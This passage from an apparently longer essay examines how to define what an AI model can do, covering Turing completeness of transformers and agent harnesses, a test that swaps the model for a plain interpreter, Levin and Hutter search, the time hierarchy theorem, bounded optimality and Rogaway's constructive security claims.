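Many papers claim that transformers, the networks behind nearly all large language models, are Turing complete. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, object that the proofs often use a different transformer for each input length, with a longer context window or more precise numbers. The paper calls such a collection a scaling family. By the same reasoning, a pocket calculator could add numbers of any length, because a factory could make one with a big enough display for each length. Turing completeness requires one fixed system that handles every length, and AI companies also sell fixed systems.

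On their account, a fixed system consists of a model, a rule for picking tokens and a context manager. The context manager is the software that decides what the model sees when the text no longer fits in the context window. It is part of what engineers call the harness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds the prompts, calls tools, tracks progress and runs the loop.

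The choice of context manager greatly changes what the same model can compute. Cui and colleagues proved some of these results and took others from earlier work:

| What the harness does | What the whole system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a short summary | At most what a computer with a fixed amount of memory can |
| Reads from the front and adds one token at the end | What a computer can with memory proportional to the length of the input |
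| Reads from the front and adds one or two tokens at the end | Everything computable |
| Lets the model read and write an outside memory | Everything computable |
| Runs Python programs | Everything computable, whatever the model |

A counting argument explains the first row. Suppose a coding assistant has a window of 50,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, and has to decide whether two documents of 80,000 tokens are identical. It summarises the first document as it reads, and everything it retains has to fit in the window, which can hold 10^250,000 different texts. There are 10^400,000 possible documents, which means that many of them leave the assistant with the same text in its window. It can't tell these apart afterwards and will answer wrongly for some of them, however good the model is.

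The last row matters most for a constructive definition because a model that builds programs needs something to run them. Once the harness can run Python, the system is Turing complete even if the model is useless, so an evaluator learns nothing about the model from the system's Turing completeness.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that no single transformer with finite precision can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it writes out its reasoning first. On long inputs, rounding makes the codes that mark each token's position repeat and turns very small weights into zero.

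Unlimited precision would only partly solve the problem. In a transformer with L layers, changing one token before the last in an input of n tokens changes the output scores by at most

C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where C depends only on the network. This bound shrinks towards zero as n grows. Changing one digit in a long sum still changes the answer, so on long enough sums the transformer can't keep the right token ahead of the wrong ones by any fixed margin.

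Agents don't have this limit. In Qiao and colleagues' design, one model chooses the next step, a second carries it out (the same model can do both), and simple tools move text in and out of a memory. They proved that for every Turing machine, some agent of this kind does the same computation.

They also tested the idea on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. In one condition, the model had to answer in a single response. In the other, it worked step by step: it picked the next operation, a tool fetched the two numbers, the model did the calculation, and another tool wrote the result back into the expression. The tools did no arithmetic and gave no hints. For expressions with 30 operations, working step by step was 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate, depending on the model. On short expressions it was sometimes no better or even worse, because every extra step adds a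 chance of error. For GLM-4.5-Air, working step by step reduced mathematical errors from 341 to 126 over the whole test, but errors such as answers in the wrong format rose from 11 to 90.

The three papers agree on more of the mathematics than their titles suggest. Cui and colleagues accept that a fixed model can be Turing complete if it may add two tokens at a time to a growing text, which is essentially Lewandowski and colleagues' set-up. The papers disagree mainly about which part of the system makes it universal. Lewandowski and colleagues treat the growing text and the loop as an ordinary way of running a language model, and so call universality intrinsic to the model. Cui and colleagues argue that context management affects computing power more than the transformer does. Qiao and colleagues deny that a single transformer is universal and reserve the term for agents. By their definition,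 the Llama 4 set-up looks more like an agent than a model, since its loop and memory lie outside the network.

They also disagree about failures. If a model gets a very long sum wrong in a single response, Lewandowski and colleagues would look for a better prompt, while Qiao and colleagues would say the model needs a memory and a loop. The experiment supports Qiao and colleagues to some extent, because the same models did much better on long expressions with a harness that couldn't do arithmetic itself. The result isn't conclusive, because nobody tried every prompt.

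Cui and colleagues' approach is the most useful for writing a capability claim because it separates parts that an evaluator can inspect and replace. They also recommend stating explicit resource budgets in such claims. Turing completeness does not establish whether a model can acquire a solution or use it robustly.

### People with pencil and paper

People are Turing complete too, because with enough paper and patience they can carry out any program by hand. Turing did this in 1952 with a chess program he had written, since he had no computer that could run it. He worked out each move on paper, which took about half an hour, and lost to the computer scientist Alick Glennie. Anyone who followed the same instructions correctly would have made the same moves, so the game tested Turing's program and not his own skill at chess.

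In *David Deutsch*, an episode of his interview podcast, Patel asked the physicist why he expects AI systems to be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch began with Turing completeness. Brains can run any program, so their hardware limits thought only through speed and memory, and people can add to both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He concluded that humans and an AI of human-like generality have the same range.

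Patel doubted that people can expand their speed and memory so easily. He also cited a literacy survey in which more than a fifth of Americans scored at the lowest level, meaning they can't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that when so many people are affected, the cause must be "software", which they could in principle change. He gave the example of Brett Hall, who says he would like to speak Mandarin. Deutsch thinks nothing about Hall's brain prevents it, but expects that Hall will never want it enough to go through learning it.

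As in David Lewis's example about speaking Finnish, the answer depends on which facts we hold fixed. Deutsch may well be right if only Hall's hardware counts, but a company that needs an interpreter in Beijing next week also has to consider what Hall has learned.

*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a more direct reply, which is that limits of quantity amount to limits of kind. On this view, only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, and finite memory limits which theories a person can consider. Deutsch concedes part of this, saying that by "any" program he doesn't literally mean any, since some route-planning problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. Elsewhere he has reserved the word "universal" for computers that don't need impracticably large resources.

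The speed gap is already enormous for ordinary programs. One laptop core carries out at least a billion simple steps per second. A person doing one step per second without sleeping would need almost 32 years to match one second of that work.

Deutsch would close the gap by attaching the laptop to the person. In a claim about what a particular person can do, the laptop is outside help, though including it may be fair when arguing about whether some ideas are forever beyond human understanding. If a computer wired to someone's brain picks all their chess moves, their games show how well the computer plays.

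### When the translation does the work

Almost any two things count as equivalent if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complex. Felleisen and Aaronson both addressed this by restricting the translation.

Felleisen compares a programming language with a larger one that has some extra construct. The smaller language can express the construct if a translator can remove it from every program through local replacements, without touching the rest. For example, a language with "while" loses little if it lacks "repeat". Wherever a program contains

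repeat s until e,

the translator can write

s; while not e do s.

Formally, a translation φ has to satisfy

φ(F(e₁, …, eₐ)) = F(φ(e₁), …, φ(eₐ))

for every construct F of the smaller language. It may change what is inside a phrase but has to leave the surrounding structure alone. The translated program also has to stop exactly when the original does. The larger language is more expressive if no such translation exists, so that removing the construct would mean reorganising whole programs.

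Variables that can change their value are a typical case. Suppose a programmer wants to count how often a program calls one small function. If the language has changeable variables, this takes one extra line in that function. Otherwise, every function that calls it, directly or through others, has to receive the current count and pass on the new one. Both languages can do the counting, but Felleisen's measure ranks the one with changeable variables higher.

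The same restriction makes sense for outside help. An evaluator who rewrites a chess position, piece by piece, in a notation the model reads more easily has made a local translation, but one who breaks the choice of a move into 500 small steps for the model to carry out has reorganised the task and done much of it. Felleisen's theory applies only to languages that differ by a few constructs, so evaluators can borrow its idea but can't use the theory as it stands to measure help.

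Aaronson discusses an argument by John Searle and other philosophers that even a waterfall runs every program, if suitably interpreted. Suppose the water can start in any of the states s₁ to sₙ, and that sᵢ always leads to the final state tᵢ. If we number the chess positions from 1 to n, then label sᵢ as position i and tᵢ as the best move in that position, the waterfall turns every position into its best move.

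Whoever writes these labels must already know the best moves. To get a chess move out of a real waterfall, someone would need one program to encode the position as a state of the water and another to read the move off the final state. Aaronson considers it overwhelmingly likely that these programs would have to solve the chess problem themselves. He conjectures that for every chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that uses similar time and memory without the waterfall. The choice of encoding can make any problem look easy. For example, if people wrote whole numbers as lists of their prime factors, factoring them would take no work.

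Complexity theorists met the same difficulty when they tried to define the hardest of the problems that computers can solve efficiently. Under a natural definition, a problem is among the hardest if an efficient program with access to a solver for it can solve all the others. Every efficiently solvable problem then qualifies, because the program can ignore the solver and solve the others itself. The usual remedy is to allow the program very little memory, so it must rely on the solver. Aaronson concludes more generally that a claim that two computations are equivalent is meaningful only if the program translating between them is too weak to do either of them alone.

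By this rule, the untrained network does a little more than the waterfall. The encoder handles one symbol at a time, so the random network has to combine the two symbols that each rule depends on. But any large enough random network would work, as the 30 different starting points showed. The encoder and decoder supplied the information about which pair leads to which output, because the researchers had trained them on the full list of rules. Llama 4 got that list in its prompt. Either system could play chess only if someone else wrote a chess program and encoded it in the starting string.

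### Taking the model away and keeping the help

A constructive definition therefore needs a limit on outside help, meaning information, instructions, feedback or ready-made parts that the model gets from someone or something else. It can't forbid all help, because even the task description comes from outside, and a model without a computer to run its code can't build much. The definition has to allow help that lets the model work on the task, but not help that does the task for it.

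An evaluator can test whether the outside help did the task by replacing the model with a plain interpreter, a program that carries out explicit instructions exactly as written and fills in nothing that is missing. The evaluator keeps all the help, including the harness, and runs the same cases under the same limits. If the interpreter succeeds about as often as the model did, the model's success is no evidence that the model can do the task.

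A plain interpreter can't read instructions in English, so someone has to translate them into its language. The two restrictions apply to this translation. It should go line by line and add no missing steps, as Felleisen's measure suggests, and the translator should be unable to do the task alone, as Aaronson's rule requires. "Try every legal move and keep the one with the highest score" translates directly, provided the help also defines the score. But "Look for weaknesses around the king" contains no steps for such a translator to write down, so a model that acts on it well has supplied the method itself.

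The replacement test gives these results for the examples so far:

| Help | With an interpreter in the model's place | What the model's success shows |
|---|---|---|
| The list of 1,857 rules, with a chess engine encoded in the starting string | The same moves | That it can look up rules |
| A finished chess engine and an instruction to pass on its moves | The same moves | That it can pass on moves |
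| The rules of chess and software that runs Python | No moves, because there is no engine to run | That it can write an engine |
| The memory and tools from the arithmetic experiment | No answer, because nothing picks an operation or calculates | That it can do long arithmetic one step at a time |
| A web browser | No moves, because nothing looks for an engine | That it can find an engine and use it |

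In the third row, the Python software makes the system Turing complete, as Cui and colleagues point out, but the model writes the engine. The last row shows why a claim has to state what help the model had. A model that downloads an engine will beat the club player just as surely as one that writes its own, so an evaluator who wants to test its programming ability would have to remove its access to the browser.

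Attackers will give a model all the help they can, so limiting help in a safety evaluation could hide dangers. The evaluator should supply whatever a plausible attacker could supply and then run the replacement test. If the help includes a working program that breaks into a server, the interpreter will break in too, which shows that the attacker didn't need the model. If only the model gets in, the safety case has to address what the model contributed.

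The test is much better at catching help that does the whole task than help that does most of it. Suppose an expert gives the model nine of the ten steps in a plan. The interpreter fails because the tenth is missing, so the model appears to deserve all the credit. An interpreter would have produced nothing from Hogarth's design for a chess engine, but Claude might not have been able to build so strong an engine without him. Evaluators can make a finer comparison by replacing the model with a much weaker one. If the weaker model also succeeds with the same help, the help probably accounts for most of the success. Evaluators can also remove the help piece by piece and see when the model starts to fail.

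Feedback is easy to overlook because each piece is small. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, but 20 of them can single out one candidate among 2^20, or about a million. A person who keeps telling the model whether it is getting closer may give it the solution without noticing. A definition should state how many such answers the model may receive, and who or what may give them.

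Limiting the length of the help would be simpler but wouldn't work by itself, because very short help can contain a complete method if there is no limit on how long the method takes. Neary and Woods's universal machine needs only 30 rules, and Shannon's perfect chess player can be described in a few lines beyond the rules of the game.

The replacement test needs a time limit for the same reason. If the help includes a checker and a loop that tries every answer, an interpreter with unlimited time will solve every checkable task that has a solution, and no model will get credit for any of them. Removing the loop from the help doesn't solve the problem, because the model can write one itself. The programming student can write one too, and so passes the replacement test without any outside help. The student therefore still counts as able to find the hole in the web server, unless the definition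 also limits how long the finished program may run.

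## Limiting how long the built program may run

There are two ways to limit how long the finished program may run each time it does the task. A definition can set a number, such as one hour on a particular computer, or a growth rate, which describes how fast the running time rises as the inputs get longer. Limiting the growth rate barely helps, though someone writing a definition of capability may well choose that option because computer scientists usually work with growth rates.

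Theorists write growth rates in "big O" notation. A program runs in time O(n²), where n is the length of the input, if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that it takes at most k·n² steps on every input longer than n₀. Both k and n₀ can be arbitrarily large. This lets theorists compare programs regardless of which computer runs them, but it also means that a program nobody could ever run can count as O(n²).

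Shannon's perfect chess player runs in constant time, O(1), the best possible growth rate. A chessboard always has 64 squares, so there is a maximum number of steps the player can need for a move. Theorists who want chess to be hard by this measure study it on n × n boards, where the time for perfect play grows exponentially with n, but club players use the ordinary 8 × 8 board.

### Levin search

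Tasks with growing inputs don't escape either, because of a search program that Leonid Levin published in 1973. It gives short programs more time than long ones. If program p is l(p) bits long, it gets a share of 2^(−l(p)) of the total time, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program half as much. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version that an ordinary computer can run, which looks roughly like this:

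```
budget = 2
repeat without end:
    for every program p of at most log2(budget) bits:
        run p on the case, and check its output,
            for at most budget * 2^(-l(p)) steps
        if the checker accepts the output:
            return it
    budget = 2 * budget
```

The shares must add up to at most 1 so that a round takes no more steps than its budget. They do if every program ends with a marker, because then no program is the beginning of another.

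If p needs t steps to solve the case and check its answer, the search stops no later than the first round that gives p at least t steps. Because the budget doubles each round, that round's budget is between 2^l(p) × t and twice that amount. The earlier rounds together use fewer steps than the last one, so the total is at most about 2^l(p) × t, multiplied by a small factor from the doubling.

The factor 2^l(p) depends on the program but not on the input, so if p runs in O(n²) steps and the checker is as fast, Levin search also runs in O(n²) steps. The NP-complete problems are a large family of puzzles whose answers are easy to check, such as Sudoku on ever bigger grids. Chedid points out that if any program solves them in polynomial time, meaning at most n^c steps for some fixed c, then Levin search also finds their solutions in polynomial time. If such a program exists, anyone who can write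 the few lines above already has one, without knowing how it works.

Levin search is useless in practice for finding even a short program. A program of 1,000 bits is only 125 characters long, perhaps three lines of code, but finding it takes about 2^1000, or 10^301, times as long as running it. If the program runs in one second on a machine that does a billion steps per second, the search would take about 3 × 10^284 years on a machine a billion times faster. Better hardware hardly helps, because doubling the speed only lets the search reach programs one bit longer in the same time. Hsu's estimated 10^8-fold gain in speed since Shannon's paper would let it reach programs 27 bits longer, or about three characters.

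### Hutter's algorithm

Levin search needs a fast checker, and some tasks don't have one. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices (tables of numbers), where he knew no faster way to check the answer than to multiply again. His algorithm works for such tasks too, and it almost removes the factor that multiplies the running time.

It starts from an exact specification of the task, which may be a slow program that does it. Let p be any program for which there is a formal proof of two facts: that p gives the right output on every input x, and that it takes at most t_p(x) steps. Hutter proved that his algorithm then does the task within

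5·t_p(x) + d_p·time(t_p, x) + c_p

steps. Here time(t_p, x) is the time it takes to work out the number t_p(x), which is usually very short. For the standard way of multiplying matrices, for instance, a suitable bound is 2n³, and a computer can work that out almost at once. The constants d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. On long enough inputs the first term is nearly all that matters, so the algorithm takes about five times as long as the bound for the best such program, and nobody has to know that program or its proof in advance.

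Volker Strassen found in 1969 that matrix multiplication can be done in c·n^2.81 steps, for some constant c. Nobody knew in 2002 whether any method could do it in, say, d·n²·log n steps. If such a method existed and had the required proof, Hutter's algorithm would run within 5d·n²·log n steps plus a constant, even if no one ever discovered the method.

The algorithm runs three processes at once. Process A gets 10% of the time and goes through all formal proofs, from short to long. Whenever a proof establishes that some program does the task within some time bound, A adds the program and its bound to a list. Process B, also with 10%, computes those bounds for the given input, sharing its time between them as in Levin search, and keeps track of the lowest. Process C gets the remaining 80%. It runs the program with the lowest bound so far for 1 step, then starts again with 2 steps, 4, 8 and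 so on, switching programs whenever B finds one with a lower bound, until a program finishes.

The factor of 5 comes from C. Its last attempt may run up to twice as long as necessary, and its earlier attempts together take about as long again, so C needs up to 4·t_p(x). Since C gets only 80% of the time, the total is up to 4/0.8 = 5 times t_p(x).

The proofs guarantee that a program's output is right, as the checker does in Levin search. They also get around a theorem by Manuel Blum, which shows that for some tasks every program can be replaced by a faster one, so no program is fastest. Hutter's algorithm ignores programs without proofs, so its speed is compared only with that of the remaining programs. If a program is provably correct but has no time bound that is easy to compute, its own running time can serve as the bound, and the factor rises from 5 to 5 + d_p.

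That is a big rise, because

d_p = 40·2^(l(p) + l(t_p)),

where l(t_p) is the length of the program that computes the bound. With 1,000 bits for both together, d_p is about 4 × 10^302. The constant c_p is about 40·2^(l(proof)+1), multiplied by something proportional to the square of the proof's length. A one-page proof of 3,000 characters has 24,000 bits, which makes c_p larger than 10^7,000. Hutter admits that the constants are "tremendous", and warns that the O notation can be severely misleading, because even 10^42 counts as O(1).

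Chedid rewrote Levin search to go through proofs instead of programs. He gives its running time as t_p(x), the time program p takes on input x, multiplied by a factor proportional to l(f)², where l(f) is the length in bits of the proof f that the search ends up using. This bound doesn't avoid the huge constants, because the search doesn't reach a proof of l(f) bits until its budget is 2^l(f) steps. The bound can therefore hold only for inputs on which p itself takes nearly that long, and if the proof is even a page long, no such input will ever come up.

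### What a growth rate leaves out

Suppose a definition says that M can do a task if M can write a program that does it in O(f(n)) steps. If any program with the required proofs meets this standard, so does Hutter's algorithm, and M only has to write the algorithm and specify the task. Hutter's algorithm is harder to write than a ten-line loop because it has to check formal proofs, and the programming student might not manage it. But for tasks with a fast checker, Levin search is enough, and the student can write that.

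A growth-rate limit excludes tasks that no efficient program can do, but it excludes them for every coder. Two general-purpose coders who can write these searches therefore get credit for the same tasks, and the claim that either coder can't do a task is true only if no coder could do it efficiently.

Coders differ in the constant that O notation drops. Achille and Soatto extended Levin's bound to searches in which a language model proposes the programs. If the model prints the right program with probability m, the search takes about 1/m times as long as running that program, multiplied by a constant for the extra time needed to run one program inside another. Levin's search is the case where m is 2^(−l(p)), with l(p) the program's length in bits. If a model prints a certain 1,000-bit program once in a million tries, its factor is about a million, compared with about 10^301 for Levin's search,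 though both are O(1).

Chedid recalls that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985 to shrink this constant by writing new programs as references to solutions already found. If the program consists of five calls to a library of 1,000 routines, each call takes about 10 bits, so the factor falls from 2^1000 to 2^50, or about 10^15. Being able to reuse earlier solutions is much of what a human programmer gains from experience, but a growth rate doesn't reflect this gain because it ignores constant factors.

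### More time solves more problems

A limit in actual steps counts the constants, so it can separate coders. It would still be of little use if some modest limit were enough to solve every solvable problem. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns ruled this out in 1965 with the time hierarchy theorem. In its modern form, if a running time T₂ grows faster than T₁·log T₁, then Turing machines with several tapes can solve some yes-or-no problems in O(T₂) steps but not in O(T₁). For example, some problems can be solved in O(n³) steps but not in O(n²). Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) note in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that without such a theorem, some amount of resources might be enough for every solvable problem.

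The proof constructs a problem on which every program under the limit fails. Consider a program D that takes another program's text as its input:

```
function D(p):
    n = length of p
    run p on its own text, for at most T(n) steps
    if it stopped and answered "yes": return "no"
    otherwise: return "yes"
```

Suppose a program q always stops within T(n) steps and gives the same answers as D. When both are given q's text as input, D gives the opposite answer to q, which contradicts the assumption. So no program can solve D's problem within T(n) steps, though D itself solves it in somewhat more.

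The full proof also has to cover a q that takes, say, 1,000 times longer than T₁ allows, since O notation ignores constant factors. It does this by adding useless lines to q, which make the text longer without changing the answers. Once the text is long enough, D's faster-growing limit makes up for the factor of 1,000.

The technical condition is that a program must be able to compute the limit T₂ within about T₂ steps. Every limit anyone would use in practice meets this condition. For contrived limits that don't, Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin showed that even an enormous increase in time may not let programs solve any new problems.

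The theorem concerns growth rates and shows that some problems are slow to solve with any program, including Levin's and Hutter's. That isn't enough to make a definition based on growth rates work, because the theorem doesn't show that one coder's programs will be slower than another's.

### The cost of imitating another machine

D needs more than T steps because it simulates p, so it has to look up each of p's instructions, carry it out and count the steps. On a Turing machine with several tapes, the best known method multiplies the number of steps by about log T, hence the logarithm in the theorem. On some other kinds of idealised computer, the overhead is only a constant factor, so the theorem is sharper.

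Le and colleagues had the same difficulty when they proved a hierarchy theorem for chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. They wanted to know whether a transformer can solve more problems if it may write more tokens. Earlier work had shown that a transformer writing about t tokens can do whatever a Turing machine does in t steps. A Turing machine needs roughly t² steps to simulate that transformer, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Converting between the two models weakens the result. The simplest argument, which uses a looser bound of t³, shows only that a transformer writing t^9 tokens can do more than one writing t.

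They sharpened it by padding the inputs with filler symbols. A padded input is longer, so the same number of tokens counts as a smaller power of its length. If n^1.01 tokens could solve no more problems than n tokens, padding would show that n^1.02 tokens couldn't either, then n^1.03, and so on up to n^9, where the cruder result gives a contradiction. So any increase in the exponent, however small, adds problems. (The transformers in this theorem calculate with numbers that get more precise as the text gets longer, which those in real products don't.)

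A time limit has to be more exact than the difference it should detect. A definition that allows computing speed to vary by a factor of a billion treats a laptop core and a person with a pencil as equivalent. Smaller factors also matter. Suppose one model's program breaks into a server in 2 hours and another's takes 10. A limit of 8 hours separates them if the definition names the computer. If it also allows any computer up to ten times faster or slower, the limit could equal anything from 48 minutes to 80 hours on the named computer, and the two models may both pass or both fail. The choice of programming language adds more variation, since the same method can easily run 50 times slower in one language than in another.

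### An inability claim based on counting operations

Sikka and Sikka (2025) use the time hierarchy theorem in *Hallucination Stations* to argue that language models can't do certain tasks. A model that reads N tokens, each represented by a list of d numbers, performs about N²·d calculations regardless of the text's content. In their measurements, one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, always performed 109,243,372,873 calculations on a 17-token prompt. Since the theorem guarantees that some tasks need more than O(N²·d) steps, they conclude that neither models nor agents built on them can do such tasks correctly. One of their examples is matrix multiplication by the standard method, which takes O(n³) steps.

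That example doesn't work because the small model wouldn't run short of calculations. Multiplying two 20 × 20 matrices takes 15,600 calculations. The prompt would have at least 800 tokens, and the model did over 6 billion calculations per token, so it would do hundreds of millions of times the required number. It may still get the answer wrong for other reasons.

Sikka and Sikka also give a numerical version of the argument, in which the task needs more calculations than the model performs in its response. That argument is sound for direct capability. They doubt that reasoning models can avoid this limit by writing a long chain of thought first, partly because each new token requires the same kind of calculation as before and partly because the models can't write enough tokens. Le and colleagues' theorem weakens the first reason by showing that a model can solve more problems when it writes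 more tokens. The second reason depends on how many tokens the model may write.

Neither version applies to agents that can run code. Any coding agent can write and run the three nested loops that multiply matrices, and the calculations then happen outside the model. So under a constructive definition, a claim that a model can't do something has to include a limit on the whole system's running time.

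### Fixing the machine and the clock

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard that limits how long a program may run. They wanted a definition of rational behaviour that AI researchers could use, and objected to one many relied on, which counts a program as rational if it eventually makes the right decision. A chess program can meet that definition and still take 10^50 times too long to move.

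Their alternative, bounded optimality, starts with a particular machine M, which can run a certain set of programs L_M. Each program l gets a value V(l, M, E), which measures how well things turn out when l runs on M in the environment E. The environment doesn't wait while the program thinks. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program in L_M has a higher value:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L_M.

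They also distinguish computable behaviour from feasible behaviour. Behaviour is computable if some program eventually produces it, and feasible on M if some program on M produces it in time. Shannon's perfect play is computable but not feasible under tournament rules.

Fixing the machine also fixes its memory. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with 8 megabytes, or 2^26 bits, which can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, about 10 to the power of 20 million. A time limit alone would not rule out Shannon's dictionary of best moves, but this memory limit does, because the dictionary is far too big to fit.

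The value an agent can achieve depends on how long its program may run. In a toy example, an agent can use one of three methods, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Russell and Subramanian prove that, with a fixed deadline, the best program uses the most valuable method that finishes in time. The agent can therefore achieve 0.2 with a 4-second deadline and 0.7 with an 8-second one.

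Bounded optimality requires the best possible program, whereas a capability claim usually requires only one that is good enough. The definition is easy to adapt, though. M can do a task if it can produce a program that succeeds on a stated machine within stated limits on memory and time.

Exact optimality is hard to prove, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser, asymptotic version. A program meets it if, in complex enough environments, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any rival does on the original machine. They would be happy with such a program "unless k were enormous". In one of their constructions, which handles deadlines not known in advance, a machine four times faster is enough. On a task with a fast checker, Levin search also meets the looser standard if any program does, but k is around 10^301 if the rival has 1,000 bits. Excluding Levin search therefore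 requires setting a limit on k.

### What growth rates are good for

Aaronson makes the best case for growth rates that I know of. Theorists usually call a program efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the input size n, and inefficient if it is exponential, like 2^n. This classification is nearly the same for any ordinary computer, and an efficient program that calls another efficient program is still efficient. Aaronson considers the gap between polynomial and exponential a useful middle ground. The difference between n steps and 2n steps is too small to be of much interest because it depends on current technology, while the difference between finite and infinite is so large that it ignores distinctions people care about, such as that between finding a solution and checking one.

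He applies it to the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. If people never exchange more than 10^20 bits before deciding whether they are talking to a human, a finite table could list a convincing reply to every possible conversation history. A computer could therefore pass in principle, but the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. This leaves open whether a program could pass without growing exponentially.

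Aaronson acknowledges weaknesses in treating polynomial time as fast and exponential time as slow. A program that takes 1.00000001^n steps is exponential and one that takes n^10000 is polynomial, but for an input of 10,000 symbols the first takes about one step and the second 10^40,000. The polynomial program becomes faster only when the input reaches about 31 trillion symbols. He replies that such programs are rare, and that in practice polynomial has turned out to mean fast, and exponential slow, surprisingly often. He also concedes that a statement about growth logically implies nothing about any particular input size, and that no finite amount of data can confirm or refute it. This is a serious drawback for an evaluator, who can run only a finite number of tests.

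These weaknesses matter less in Aaronson's field, where people study whole classes of problems and the programs they compare weren't designed to exploit the definition. But a capability claim usually concerns one model and tasks of a known size, such as one make of web server. Aaronson's discussion of the Turing test also uses a fixed size, 10^20 bits. He explains in a footnote that he chose a fixed length partly because human conversation is finite, so it is unclear whether the test makes sense for arbitrarily long conversations.

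Growth rates can still help with choosing the limit, because they show how quickly it will go out of date. If computers get 1,000 times faster, a program that takes n² steps can handle inputs about 32 times longer in the same time, while a program that takes 2^n steps can handle inputs only about 10 symbols longer. If the best known method for a task takes 2^n steps, a claim that a model can't do the task can stay true through many years of better hardware, as long as nobody finds a better method.

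Suppose a definition allows 10^26 steps, roughly what a data centre with tens of thousands of AI chips can do in a month. Within that limit, Levin search can find a program that takes a million steps only if the program is at most about 8 characters long. The limit also excludes the student's loop for crashing the web server. But the student could run the loop first and then hand in a one-line program that prints the answer, so the definition has to count the time spent finding the program as well.

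## Counting the cost of finding the program

The one-line program exists whether or not the student runs the loop. Suppose the shortest input that crashes the web server is 215 bytes long. About 10^518 different programs print 215 bytes and stop. One of them prints that input in a fraction of a second, but the student would need about 10^500 years to find out which one.

Any task with a finite number of cases, each with a right answer, has a fast program that looks up the answers in a stored table. If a definition limits only the program's running time, and counts M as capable of a task whenever a suitable program exists, then M again counts as capable of all these tasks.

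### Existing and being findable

Aaronson's table of replies to every possible conversation wouldn't fit in the observable universe, so a limit on program length would exclude it. He considers the speculation that no program much better than the table can pass the Turing test, and that every program that passes is therefore hopelessly slow, big or long. In a footnote, he credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with the idea that a fast, compact program might exist but finding it might take exponential resources. A computer could then simulate a human brain efficiently, though perhaps no human could ever write the program. Limits on running time, memory and length would not exclude such a program.

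Aaronson also shows that mathematicians implicitly consider the computation needed to find a number when they say they know it. The largest known prime in 2011 was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The next prime after it is also a specific number, and an easily written program is certain to print it eventually, but nobody would claim to have beaten the record by describing that prime or writing the program. Aaronson explains that we have a fast method for printing the digits of 2^k − 1, but no method that we can prove is fast for finding the next prime.

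### Rogaway and the collisions nobody knew

Cryptographers faced the same problem with hash functions. A hash function turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length (160 bits for SHA-1). People use the code as a fingerprint of a file, so nobody should be able to find a collision, meaning two different texts with the same code.

*Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) explains why this requirement is hard to write down. There are 2^161 − 1 texts of at most 160 bits, so a hash function with only 2^160 codes must give two of them the same code, which is called a collision. A short program that prints two such texts therefore exists, and it runs only as long as the printing takes. *A footnote on collision-resistance* includes a joke version of this program for SHA-512, with most of the two texts missing. If "collision-resistant" means that no efficient program outputs a collision,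 then no hash function of this kind is collision-resistant. People actually mean that nobody knows such a program, which looks like a statement about humanity rather than mathematics.

When Rogaway wrote, nobody knew two texts with the same SHA-1 hash. In 2017, researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google found a pair after computing the function about 2^63 times. The program that prints their collision is no faster than it would have been in 2007, and the only difference is that someone has since done the computation needed to find it.

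The usual solution is to define security for a large family of hash functions and pick one at random after the attacker's program is finished. A program that stores collisions would then need one for every function in the family. Rogaway objects that SHA-1 is a single function, that NIST, the US standards agency, never said it had picked SHA-1 at random, and that an attacker's goal is to publish a collision for that function.

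He leaves "collision-resistant" undefined and changes the form of the theorems. Suppose a company signs a document by signing its hash code, using a signature method that is itself sound. The company wants to know that its signatures are safe if the hash function is. Rogaway distinguishes three ways to state this:

| Form of theorem | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Existential | If a good attack on the signatures exists, a good collision-finder exists |
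| Code-constructive | If you know a good attack on the signatures, you know a good collision-finder |
| Black-box-constructive | If you possess any means of attacking the signatures, you possess a means of finding collisions |

The existential form is worthless because a good collision-finder exists whether or not the signatures can be forged. The code-constructive form comes with a procedure for turning the attack's code into a collision-finder. Anyone who can forge the signatures can therefore produce a collision, so the signatures are safe as long as nobody can produce one. In the black-box form, the procedure only has to run the attack, not read its code. Rogaway mentions that the attack could come from a sealed device or even a person's brain. This form is the strongest, since anyone who knows the code can also run it.

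Capability claims should be constructive rather than existential. "Some program breaks into this server within an hour" is existential, so it is equally true whichever coder we have in mind. A constructive claim, such as "Give M this task and you will get such a program", is about what M can do. This form also suits language models, because a developer can run a model without understanding how it works.

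### Adding the program's length to its running time

A cipher scrambles messages with a secret key. To measure how secure one is, cryptographers imagine an attacker who may ask for a certain number of scrambled messages and has to tell the cipher from a random scrambler. The attack's advantage, Adv(A), is the difference between how often program A answers "cipher" when it faces the cipher and when it faces the random scrambler. The insecurity of the cipher is then

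insecurity(q, t) = max Adv(A),

over all programs A that make at most q requests and run for at most time t.

If a cipher is secure only when it resists all programs that run within time t, and t counts steps, then AES-128, a widely used cipher, is broken. It has 2^128 possible keys, or about 3 × 10^38, but "all programs" includes one that contains a sorted table of how each key scrambles a certain message. That program needs only about 128 comparisons to find the right key.

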